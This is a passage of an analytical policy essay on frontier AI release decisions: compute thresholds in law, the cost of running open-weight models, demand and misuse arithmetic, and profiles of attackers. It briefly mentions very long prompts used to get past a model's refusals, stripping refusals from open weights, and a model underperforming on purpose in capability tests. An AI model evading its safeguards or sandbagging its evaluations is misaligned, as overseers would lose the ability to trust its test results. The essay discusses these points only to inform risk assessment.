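- If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has the lead.
- If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and will delay until it can.
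- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

None of these covers a close race against careless competitors, the concern that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy. In such a race, the company can argue that its models add little marginal risk. If it makes this argument while the overall risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits of going ahead and its efforts to warn the public. When the argument plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

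Marginal risk is a sensible test for a single release, but it works badly when every company uses it. Each can justify its release by pointing to the others, so the least careful developer sets the standard for all. Anthropic responds that a company that stops alone lets developers with weaker protections take the lead.

A lot therefore depends on whether one company's restraint influences the others. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it does, because good practices attract staff and customers, and rivals then copy those practices. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, so he is describing his own company's strategy. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that, on the day the essay appeared, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.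 The policy allows the company to do this even when no threshold requires it.

### From parameter counts to a compute line

Early US rules treated a model's size as a sign of danger. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI defined the models of concern partly by size, which had to be at least tens of billions of parameters. It also required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and asked NTIA to study models with widely available weights.

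In July 2024, NTIA recommended that the government not restrict such weights for the time being, but collect evidence on the risks, compare it with agreed warning signs, and act if the marginal risk became serious enough. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the recommendation is now mainly of historical interest, as an early official attempt to make openness depend on evidence about particular models rather than on a general view of open source.

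Parameter count has an obvious weakness, which is that it ignores how long a developer trained the model. A common approximation for training compute includes both:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in training. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ operations. If its developer trains it on ten times as much text, the compute rises tenfold while the parameter count stays the same. Compute therefore reflects the amount of training text as well as the model's size, and later laws have relied on it more than on size.

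### The EU's threshold and its open-source exemption

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. But a developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite exceeding this threshold, and the European Commission can apply the same rules to models below it.

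When making these additions, the Commission can consider other attributes, including parameter count, training data, test results, autonomy and the tools a model can use. It can also consider reach, and the Act presumes that a model has a large effect on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Few other texts, legal or voluntary, set a numerical threshold for demand.

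Developers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. To qualify for this exemption, they must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and publish its weights and information about its design and use. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude models that developers charge for and models whose licences forbid commercial use or limit the number of users.

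The exemption does not cover models above the systemic-risk threshold, so a developer that publishes such a model's weights has the same duties as one that keeps them private. This suggests that the exemption exists less because open models are safer than because outsiders can already see much of the information the paperwork would contain.

The Act does not prescribe which users should get which access, but its Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, gives examples of safeguards that limit access. These include restricting an API to vetted users, widening access gradually as monitoring results come in, and holding back the weights at first. Meta declined to sign the code when it appeared in July 2025.

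### Compute and revenue in California

Most requirements of California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply only to developers that meet both a computing threshold and a revenue threshold. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A "large frontier developer" is one that had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year.

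According to the law firm ZwillGen, all frontier developers must publish a transparency report on matters such as intended uses when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risk. Lawfare summarises this as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, for example through a cyberattack. This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's. But the law makes release depend only on disclosure, so developers do not need the state's permission.

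Legislators added the revenue threshold, initially $100 million, to avoid burdening smaller start-ups, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A later Assembly analysis records that they raised it to $500 million after opposition. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a company with $5 billion each train the same model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and publish the weights. Both owe a transparency report, but only the larger company has to publish a safety framework, even though the two downloads are equally dangerous.

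Revenue is somewhat linked to risk, because a company with high revenue probably has many users and can afford the largest training runs. The link weakens as training gets cheaper. In 2025 Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor, that its Sonnet 3.7 model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick quoted in Willison (2025). Investors can provide that much to a company with no revenue.

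Frameworks similar to California's SB 53 have spread to New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report on putting the law into practice. The report describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later rules, by letting companies design their own safety practices and giving public bodies the means to check them. Which companies the law should cover remains an important question in the report.

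### The US voluntary terms of 2026

The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements, and outsiders know less about them. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order rules out a licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis from October, describes the result as licensing in practice, partly because of the export controls the government applied to Anthropic's models that month. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reports that the administration was still withholding information about the framework in early November.

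The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, is also voluntary. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to using embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-like access. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls were due by the end of January 2027.

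These terms cover how a company runs itself. They could make any release decision more careful, but they do not specify which capabilities call for a narrower release or which users should get access first. The June framework might, since someone has to decide which models the government sees early, but the criteria are not public.

### Whether a compute line catches the right models

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published information that makes the 10²⁶ line look badly placed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, added that some of the models were well below the line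 (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

backslashN (2026) saw the disclosure as bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute, in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. But the disclosure covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, the threshold covers the most capable models but misses others that were ahead of the field when they were released.

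Better algorithms also change what a fixed line means. Suppose capability depends roughly on effective compute:

E = C × A

C is the number of operations, and A is how efficiently the developer uses them compared with some starting year. If A triples, a developer can train an equally good model with a third of the operations. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient. On those figures, an equally strong model would now take about 10²⁶ operations, which is the legal threshold. Any further gain in efficiency would put such a model below the threshold, so the law would cover only stronger models than before, even though nobody had changed it.

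A threshold of 10²⁶ operations can also cover models that pose little risk, such as one produced by an inefficient training run or a video model that is no help to an attacker. More compute does increase risk by making models more capable, but capability also depends on data and algorithms.

Defenders of compute thresholds, such as Heim and Koessler in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), reply that the threshold should act as a first filter. A developer plans its computing budget in advance, so it can tell before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold, whereas capability tests need a model to test. Counting operations is also faster and cheaper than testing capabilities, and a model cannot distort the count by doing badly on purpose, as it might in a test. Regulators can then save capability tests for the few models that cross the threshold.

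This is a good argument for having a compute threshold, but it does not show that 10²⁶ is the right one. Covering too many models does little harm if the next step is only a report, while a dangerous model below the threshold may get no scrutiny at all. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ operations, and McCandlish expects this to cover more Claude models. If efficiency tripled every year, a tenfold cut would offset about two years of progress (3² = 9), after which legislators would have to lower the threshold again. The European Commission can adjust its threshold without a new act of parliament, and SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027.

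Compute is also easier for developers to measure than for anyone else. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* stated that no existing model met the 10²⁶ threshold, while the Carnegie Endowment cited outside analysts who thought a few did. Developers usually keep the figures secret for competitive reasons, and Kaplan says public estimates of Anthropic's compute have typically been too high. A regulator would need a right to see the figures. Even a developer may not know the final total before release, because SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning, so an update could push a model over the threshold after release.

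Companies could instead measure the result of training rather than the input. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. A more efficient algorithm would lower the loss, so the limit would not go out of date as a limit on the input does. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, where models learn to write code and solve science problems. A limit based on loss alone could therefore miss the skills that make a model useful to a hacker.

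### Whether companies keep their promises

Policies and laws are good evidence of what a company has committed to and which attributes its leaders or legislators thought mattered, but poor evidence that anyone keeps those commitments. Some of the best public evidence of compliance comes from the companies themselves. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The omission seems more serious than the delay, because a weak test can make a model look safer than it is.

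Anthropic now commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but this covers procedure, not results. Outside review of its risk reports is required only when the oversight trust asks for it or when a report covering a model that can automate AI research omits important information.

Reviewers who do get access may be unable to share what they learn. METR, an evaluation organisation, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement without being able to check it, though this is better than having to trust Anthropic's.

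A company can also meet its own safety standard by changing the standard. In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic first applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards to a model, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers those safeguards had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, not from a few employees stealing the weights. That may well be right, but a reader who checked only whether Anthropic met its standard would miss this change.

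SB 53 makes some promises enforceable, because a large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes or face penalties. But the law may not cover every promise in a voluntary policy. Anthropic, for example, addresses the law's definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents, so it could break a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy without necessarily breaking the law. Even perfect compliance would not show that a threshold reduces harm. Showing that would require comparing what people do with similar models released under different conditions.

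## Measurements of cost, ease of use and demand

What people do with a released model depends partly on whether they can afford it and get it to work. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calls a model available once its developer lets outsiders have it, and accessible only to people with the money, equipment and skill to use it. An enormous model with free weights can still be accessible to few people, while almost anyone with a phone can use a closed model through a free chat page, although nobody can download it.

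### Three axes of access

Solaiman and colleagues divide access into three axes. Resourcing is the hardware and money that people need to run a model. Technical usability is the software and skill they need. Utility is whether the model suits their purpose once it is running, for example because it works in their language. Each axis has several variables, and most of them affect both benefit and misuse:

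| Axis | Variable | Effect on benefit | Effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resourcing | Access to hardware | Free cloud credits let researchers with little money run a model | Malicious users can claim the credits too |
| Resourcing | Price of output | High prices exclude some users | High prices discourage attackers who need a lot of output |
| Technical usability | Chat pages and apps | People without technical training can use the model | Unskilled attackers can too, for example with apps that make fake sexual images of real people |
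| Technical usability | Skill needed to run or alter the model | Many people who could benefit lack the skill | Laypeople cannot carry out sophisticated attacks until they learn more |
| Utility | Languages | More people can use the model in their own language | Attackers can work in languages that companies barely monitor |
| Utility | Length of text the model accepts | The model can work on long documents | Attackers can use very long prompts to get past its refusals |

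A developer can use this list to decide what to measure, but Solaiman and colleagues do not weigh the benefits against the risks. A release decision should depend mainly on whether a change helps attackers more than it helps everyone else. A chat page most helps people who could not have used an API, a group that includes most of the public but few skilled hackers.

Solaiman and colleagues also compared four leading language models of early 2025. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek v3 had open weights, while GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were closed. People could chat with all four, reach them through an API and fine-tune them. The difference between open and closed therefore mattered mainly to people who wanted to run a model privately, which they could do only with the two open models and had to pay for themselves.

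### The cost of running Llama 3.1 405B

Their main example of that expense is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights. The calculation starts with memory:

memory in gigabytes = weights in billions × bits per weight ÷ 8

1. At 8 bits per weight the model takes up 405 GB, and at its original 16 bits it takes up 810 GB.
2. An Nvidia H100, a graphics card made for AI, holds 80 GB. At 8 bits, 405 ÷ 80 is 5.1, so six cards could hold the weights. Solaiman and colleagues give a minimum of eight, probably because the model needs some spare memory and manufacturers usually sell servers with eight cards. At 16 bits, 810 ÷ 80 is 10.1, so the minimum is 11.
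3. Each card cost about $25,000. Eight cost $200,000 and 11 cost $275,000.

Solaiman and colleagues put the cost of the 16-bit version at $300,000, which matches 12 cards. The model needs the twelfth card to handle the longest text it accepts, because storing its intermediate results for that text takes another 123 GB. That brings the total to 933 GB, enough to fill 11.7 cards of 80 GB each.

Electricity adds little. Running eight cards all year would cost about $8,700 at average US prices. Servers, maintenance and staff cost extra.

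Renting eight cards instead of buying them cost $66 an hour at $8.25 per card, or about $578,000 for a year of continuous use. The model took about five seconds to answer a short request with 500 tokens of input and 100 of output. If the server handled one request at a time, each would cost about 9 cents, or $183 per million input tokens. (The paper gives $18.34, but its own figures work out to ten times that.) Commercial hosts charged about $5 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens, or 0.4 cents for the same request.

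Hosts can charge over 20 times less because they process many customers' requests on the same cards at once. The cost of access therefore depends on demand as well as model size, since a popular model keeps the cards busy.

### The same calculation in late 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was a leading open-weight model in late 2026. Franzen expected it to become the best once Moonshot released the weights (*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). Moonshot released them in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July, so hardware figures for K3 should apply to both.

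Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, mostly stored at 4 bits each. If all of them were stored at 4 bits, they would take up 1,400 GB. TechNews 科技新報's *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026) reports that the download is 1,560 GB. It is presumably larger because some parts use more than 4 bits.

The weights take up 1,560 GB, so six of Nvidia's B300 cards, at 288 GB each, could hold them. *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, recommends at least eight cards of this generation. Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026) reports Chinese prices of up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times the US price, which implies a US price of roughly $570,000 to $680,000. Renting costs about $10.85 per card per hour, based on EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

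Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens on Moonshot's servers. This is the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, both of which are closed models (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

| | Llama 3.1 405B, early 2025 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the weights | 405 GB at 8 bits | About 1,560 GB, mostly at 4 bits |
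| Smallest recommended set-up | 8 H100 cards | 8 B300 or similar cards |
| Price to buy | $200,000 for the cards | $570,000 to $680,000 for the server |
| Price to rent | $66 an hour | $87 an hour |
| Hosted price per million tokens | $5 in, $16 out | $2 in, $10 out |
| Hosted price of a short request | 0.4 cents | 0.2 cents |

The cost of the hardware to run a leading open model privately has roughly tripled, while the price of a request to a hosted copy has halved. Someone renting eight B300 cards would have to send about 43,000 short requests an hour, or 12 a second, before renting became cheaper than paying a host. Below that volume, the main reasons to run the weights oneself are privacy, control and the ability to alter the model. These reasons apply to hospitals, researchers and people who want to avoid monitoring.

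Other estimates of the hardware cost of running K3 vary widely. 凤凰网's *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026), from a Chinese news site, cites Moonshot's advice to use at least 64 cards and puts their total price at 25.6 million yuan, or about $3.8 million. A user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running K3 on 16 older cards, which would cost about $430,000 at the list price of $27,000 each given by 凤凰网.

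Much of the gap reflects the difference between getting the model to run and serving many people quickly. The lower figure applies to an attacker who needs one private copy, while something closer to the higher one applies to a company that wants to compete with Moonshot's own service. A risk assessment that used the 64-card figure for an attacker would overstate the barrier almost ninefold.

### Why cost is a weak barrier

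Few people have $600,000 for a server, but they have at least four ways around the price.

Individuals can rent eight B300 cards for about $2,100 a day or $62,000 a month. At those prices, most could experiment with the model for a weekend but could not afford to run it for long.

Users can compress a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. The rental marketplace Vast offers 1-bit and 2-bit versions of Kimi K3 that fit on one server, according to its *Kimi K3* page. At 2 bits, the weights would take at least 700 GB. TechRadar's *Supermicro just launched a $93,000 AI desktop* describes a desktop computer with 748 GB of memory, which might just hold them. But compression can make a model less capable. 凤凰网 describes heavily compressed copies of an earlier model, DeepSeek V3, that gave poor answers and crashed after a few hundred words when run on gaming cards. A developer would need to test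 compressed copies to find out which dangerous abilities they keep.

Users can run a smaller model, such as one distilled from a larger one. Solaiman and colleagues cite an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that runs on a personal computer. They also cite Microsoft's phi-3-mini, which runs on a phone and had benchmark results comparable to those of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Small models usually lag behind the best large ones, so they matter most when older models already had the dangerous ability.

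They can also pay another company to run the full model. Together AI's *Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro API* (2026) lists it at the same price as Moonshot, $10 per million output tokens. Writing 100,000 scam emails of 500 tokens each would therefore cost about $500. That price would hardly deter a scammer, although the host could notice the emails and close the account.

Legal limits on hardware can raise these costs without cutting off supply. The US requires a licence to sell B300 chips to China, but Ferreira found them openly on sale there. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, describes financing documents in which Moonshot rents 32 B300 servers for about $2 million each, roughly 350% above the US rate. Moonshot disputes the documents.

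The need for skill is also a barrier, but it can fall quickly. The user who ran K3 on 16 older cards found that one standard program failed because of a memory bug and another worked. The user then published the settings, so the next person with the same hardware could skip most of that work.

Cost therefore affects who runs a model privately more than who can use it at all. If high hardware costs push ordinary users towards hosted services, a larger share of the people who still run private copies may have something to hide. Hardware cost would then be a poor substitute for checking users, even though it reduces the number of private copies.

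### How to measure demand

Nobody can observe demand directly, and each of the usual measures misses something:

- **Downloads** count copies of the weights. One download may be a student's test or may supply a company with millions of customers. Developers often publish on several sites, and some copies never pass through a site at all. Solaiman and colleagues cite a social media post about people around Stanford sharing Llama weights on USB sticks.
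- **Users** usually means accounts on the developer's own service. This leaves out people who use the model through another host or inside another company's app.
- **Revenue** shows what people will pay, but it leaves out free use and changes with the price. K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, according to 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, and K3.1 Pro costs $10. If customers bought the same number of output tokens, revenue from them would fall by a third with no change in use.

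The number of requests probably measures exposure better than any of these, but only the companies running the model can count them. California's revenue threshold for AI developers has a related weakness, because a developer whose model runs mainly on other companies' servers may earn little from it even if many people use it.

Attention is an even weaker sign. According to Hugging Face's chief executive, K3 received more than 4,000 likes on the site within 30 minutes, the fastest start of any release there (quoted in 张, 2026, *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*). Most of the people who liked it probably could not have run it.

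### Demand as a benefit and a commercial incentive

Heavy use is evidence of benefit because people rarely keep paying for a product they don't find useful. If a million people would each gain $20 a month from a model, limiting it to 1,000 testers gives up nearly $20 million of benefit every month. A developer that ignores demand will overlook this loss when deciding whether to restrict the model.

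Demand measures the benefit to users, but a model may also harm other people. Apps that make fake sexual images have customers, and the apps' popularity makes the harm to victims worse. Demand can also understate benefit. A few hundred safety researchers may use a model very little and still find a flaw that affects everyone.

Developers want wide use because each additional customer of a hosted model brings in money, which helps pay for the next model. Solaiman and colleagues note that competition pushes companies towards faster launches, wider access and less friction for users. Safeguards can work against all three. When a filter wrongly blocks a harmless request, the customer may move to a competitor.

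Publishing weights can also be profitable. Moonshot sells access to its own hosted copies, and its K3 licence sets extra terms for companies that offer the model as a service and exceed a certain revenue or number of users, according to 快刀青衣. Solaiman and colleagues add that cheap open models can become a lasting part of other companies' systems, partly because users can keep the same version for as long as they like.

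Companies that sell hardware and hosting benefit too, no matter who made the model. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published a letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights too early. By 28 July, 133 organisations had signed, according to 张, who argues that providers of computing power gain most from models like K3. Their commercial interest does not make their argument wrong, but it is a reason to scrutinise a developer's or supplier's estimate of how much the public needs a model as closely as any other sales forecast.

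### Whether wider use leads to more harm

Solaiman and colleagues expect wider access to bring both more people who benefit and more malicious users. If each of a model's N users has a chance p of trying to misuse it, the expected number of misusers is N × p. With p at one in 100,000, a pilot with 1,000 users would probably have none, while a service with 100 million users would have about 1,000.

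For fraud and harassment, where each misuser adds some harm, the total should rise roughly in line with use. The relationship is different for a catastrophe that needs only one attacker. The chance that at least one user is an attacker is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose one user in a million would attempt such an attack and could succeed. The chance of having at least one such user is 0.1% among 1,000 users, 63% among a million, and almost 100% among 10 million. Growing from 10 million users to 100 million would add attackers but barely change the chance of having at least one, whereas restricting access to 1,000 people would greatly reduce that chance. On these assumptions, demand matters most when a developer is deciding whether to expand access beyond a small group.

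The assumptions favor the theory, because p is unlikely to stay constant. Attackers may be keener than the public and sign up first, in which case the second million users would include fewer of them than the first. Vetting lowers both p and N, so comparing a vetted pilot with a public launch cannot separate the effect of having fewer users from the effect of selecting them.

Solaiman and colleagues do not measure how harm changes with use. They cite cases in which attackers consulted popular chatbots, people used ChatGPT and Google's Bard to write malicious code, and people used image apps to target children. These cases show that popular products are misused, but they do not show that popularity caused the misuse, because the products were also easy to use and fairly capable, and journalists were more likely to look into them. The cases also lack user counts, so they cannot show whether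 misuse grew faster or slower than use.

A developer could learn more by opening the same model to different countries or customer groups at different times and comparing the rate of confirmed misuse as each group grew. Because the model would be the same, its abilities could not explain a difference in the rate. The developer would still have to allow for changes in who was joining and in its own efforts to detect misuse.

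The number of people who use a model can also differ from the number who see its outputs, so it may be a poor guide to the harm from disinformation. Solaiman and colleagues point out that AI-generated disinformation has an effect only if people see it. One user with a large following could mislead more people than thousands of users with none.

### What the developer needs

Higher demand can also increase the risk per user if it outgrows the developer's ability to respond to misuse. Solaiman and colleagues break this ability into defining misuse, detecting it, intervening, and reducing the model's reach if necessary. All of these cost money, and different user groups have different needs.

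If a service receives 10 million requests a day and its filter flags one in 1,000, people have to check 10,000 requests a day. If each reviewer can handle 200 a day, the company needs 50 reviewers. If use doubles and the company hires no more reviewers, half of the flagged requests go unread. Automated monitoring reduces the number of reviewers needed, but it takes computing power and makes mistakes that someone has to correct. New languages add to the work because the company needs reviewers who understand them. Solaiman and colleagues cite Facebook's failure to control hate speech in Myanmar as a warning about unequal monitoring.

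Hosting needs computing power before any monitoring begins. Renting 64 B300 cards, the minimum Moonshot suggests for K3, would cost about $6.1 million a year at the November price. On 19 July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions because it lacked computing power, according to a headline from the Chinese news outlet Yicai that is listed below 吕 (2026), *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*.

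Eight days later Moonshot published K3's weights, and 张 reports that several outside hosts, including Together AI and Fireworks, supported the model from the first day. The shortage probably did not cause the release, since Moonshot had already promised the weights in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. But the release let other companies serve users whom Moonshot could not, and let those companies decide how closely to monitor those users.

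Publishing weights shifts most of the cost of running a model to the people who download it, which gives developers with little money a practical reason to do so. This may partly explain why small organisations made many of the most open releases in Solaiman's 2023 sample. The developers least able to monitor a hosted model may therefore be the most likely to publish weights, even though they cannot monitor how downloaded copies are used. They may also have had less money to test the model before release.

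## Evidence on intended users and likely misusers

The people a developer wants to reach are rarely the only ones who use its model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the example of WormGPT, a chatbot launched in 2023 that criminals use for phishing and malware. Its creator built it on GPT-J, one of the fully open models in Solaiman's sample. The wrong people can also gain access to closed systems. In August 2025, hackers stole the access tokens of a sales chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records, then used the tokens to copy large amounts of data.

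An assessment by audience should profile both the legitimate users and the people who might misuse the model. For legitimate users, the main questions are what work they do, what kind of access that work requires, what they would lose without the model, and whether they can keep an account secure. A hospital with two security staff might gain more from a model that finds software flaws than a bank with 500 would, because the bank can already find many of them. But the hospital may also be worse at protecting its login.

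Requests alone often don't show which kind of user is asking. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes a request for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. A defender checking that a repair works and an attacker trying to break into unrepaired sites could both make this request in exactly the same words.

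### Six attributes of a threat actor

Kembery and Reed would have developers profile each user group, but they give no scale for doing so. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, provides one for attackers. It has six attributes, each with four or five tiers:

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Main basis for the tiers |
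|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing apps | Makes breakthroughs in AI | A standard vocabulary for describing hackers |
| Domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has intuitive mastery | Research on skill and unwritten know-how |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more | Studies of how terrorist groups are structured |
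| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, lasting facilities | Whether the actor can reach, control and scale its assets |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Costs of past attacks |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months | Terrorists' planning times and hackers' time inside networks |

Technical sophistication here means skill with AI, while domain knowledge means skill in a field such as biology or hacking. Someone in the second tier of technical sophistication can run their own copy of a model, and someone in the fourth can alter its weights. Infrastructure is what an actor already has, as distinct from what its money could buy.

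Past attacks provide fairly concrete evidence for the money tiers. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000 in 2026 prices. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. These attackers did not have AI, so a similar attack may cost a different amount now.

The evidence for the time tiers is weaker. The terrorism data cover preparation before an attack, but only 272 of 1,360 cases had usable dates. The hacking data cover the time between a break-in and its discovery, a median of 14 days in 2025. Zhang treats both as rough proxies.

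A full profile gives one tier for each attribute. Zhang's first example is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone for several months, has little money and can use a shared university laboratory. The second is a criminal group of five with better AI skills and more money but little knowledge of its targets. Calling both "moderately capable" would hide that they need different things from a model. The researcher might want help with planning, so Zhang suggests testing the model with people who have expertise in biology. The criminals might want it to fill gaps in their knowledge over several sessions.

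The tiers are sometimes hard to apply, even for Zhang. He describes the researcher as having minimal experience beyond consumer AI apps, which matches the lowest technical tier, but puts them in the second. He also assesses the taxonomy's quality himself and does not report testing whether several people would classify the same actor the same way.

A larger limitation is that the six attributes describe what someone could do, but not whether they want to or how many such people there are. A university microbiologist with no interest in weapons could have nearly the same profile as the radicalised one. The attributes affect how much harm an attacker can do, but most users who have them are simply competent people.

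### How companies describe attackers

Zhang also compared the safety policies of 12 AI developers as of April 2026. The coding company Magic gave the most precise description of a misuser: a "talented Computer Science undergrad level malicious actor" who spends three months and $1 million on computing power to attack critical infrastructure. An evaluator could design a test around that person, although Magic does not specify whether they have helpers or special equipment.

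Other policies are harder to turn into a test. Google DeepMind's policy refers to "low to medium resourced actors" without giving a budget. Microsoft's defines an expert as someone with PhD-level education in a related field, but does not define "well-resourced". OpenAI's describes a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, but elsewhere mentions only "terrorists" and "professional hackers". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia do not describe the attackers for either hacking or weapons of mass destruction.

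Vague descriptions of attackers make results hard to compare. Two companies could both report that their models give "low-skilled" attackers little help, even if one tested people with no training and the other tested science graduates. A company may have more detailed descriptions in private, but outsiders cannot use them to interpret its published results.

Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly not published such descriptions. These developers arguably need them most, because they cannot withdraw a model after release if they guessed wrong about attackers.

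### One test result and two attackers

Suppose a coding model breaks into a simulated company network on 2% of attempts, and each attempt costs $100 in computing power. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.98^k, which is the same formula used for the chance of at least one attacker among many users.

The first attacker is a lone novice at hacking who uses existing apps, has no special equipment and can spend $500 over a few days. That pays for five attempts and gives a 10% chance of success. The second is a group of 20 people with defined roles, their own servers, $2 million and six months. Some members can alter a model's weights. Spending just $10,000 gives the group 100 attempts and an 87% chance of success.

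A developer worried only about the novice might offer the model to the public on its own servers and limit each account to a few attempts. The group could get around that limit by opening accounts under many names, so a developer worried about the group might reserve the hacking abilities for vetted users.

But the group might not need the model. If its own hackers would break in 95% of the time anyway, the model can add at most five percentage points, which is less than the ten it adds for a novice who would otherwise have no chance. A developer that considered only this group might reasonably publish the weights, but might not if it also considered novices. Publishing would also weaken the assumption that novices cannot get past safeguards, since a more skilled person could remove the refusals and share the altered copy.

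The number of attackers matters too. If 1,000 novices and ten funded groups tried, about 96 novices and about nine groups would succeed. Each group might do far more damage than a novice, but the test did not measure damage.

Real attempts are not independent, because a network may have no flaw that the model can find, however often it tries. Still, a test's budget can change its result considerably. Zhang cites work by AISI in which models did better on hacking tasks when they could process more text, so a test with a small budget may underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do.

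Zhang wants companies to fix their attacker profiles before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. Otherwise a company could see the results and then choose the attacker that makes its model look safest. He proposes that outside auditors check whether the tests match the profiles, and that a public registry record both.

### How vetted access works

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now also called Daybreak, shows how a developer can put an assessment by audience into practice. The February pilot used automated identity checks, and OpenAI then added higher tiers for people willing to provide more proof that they are defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. On OpenAI's help page in early December, there were three levels:

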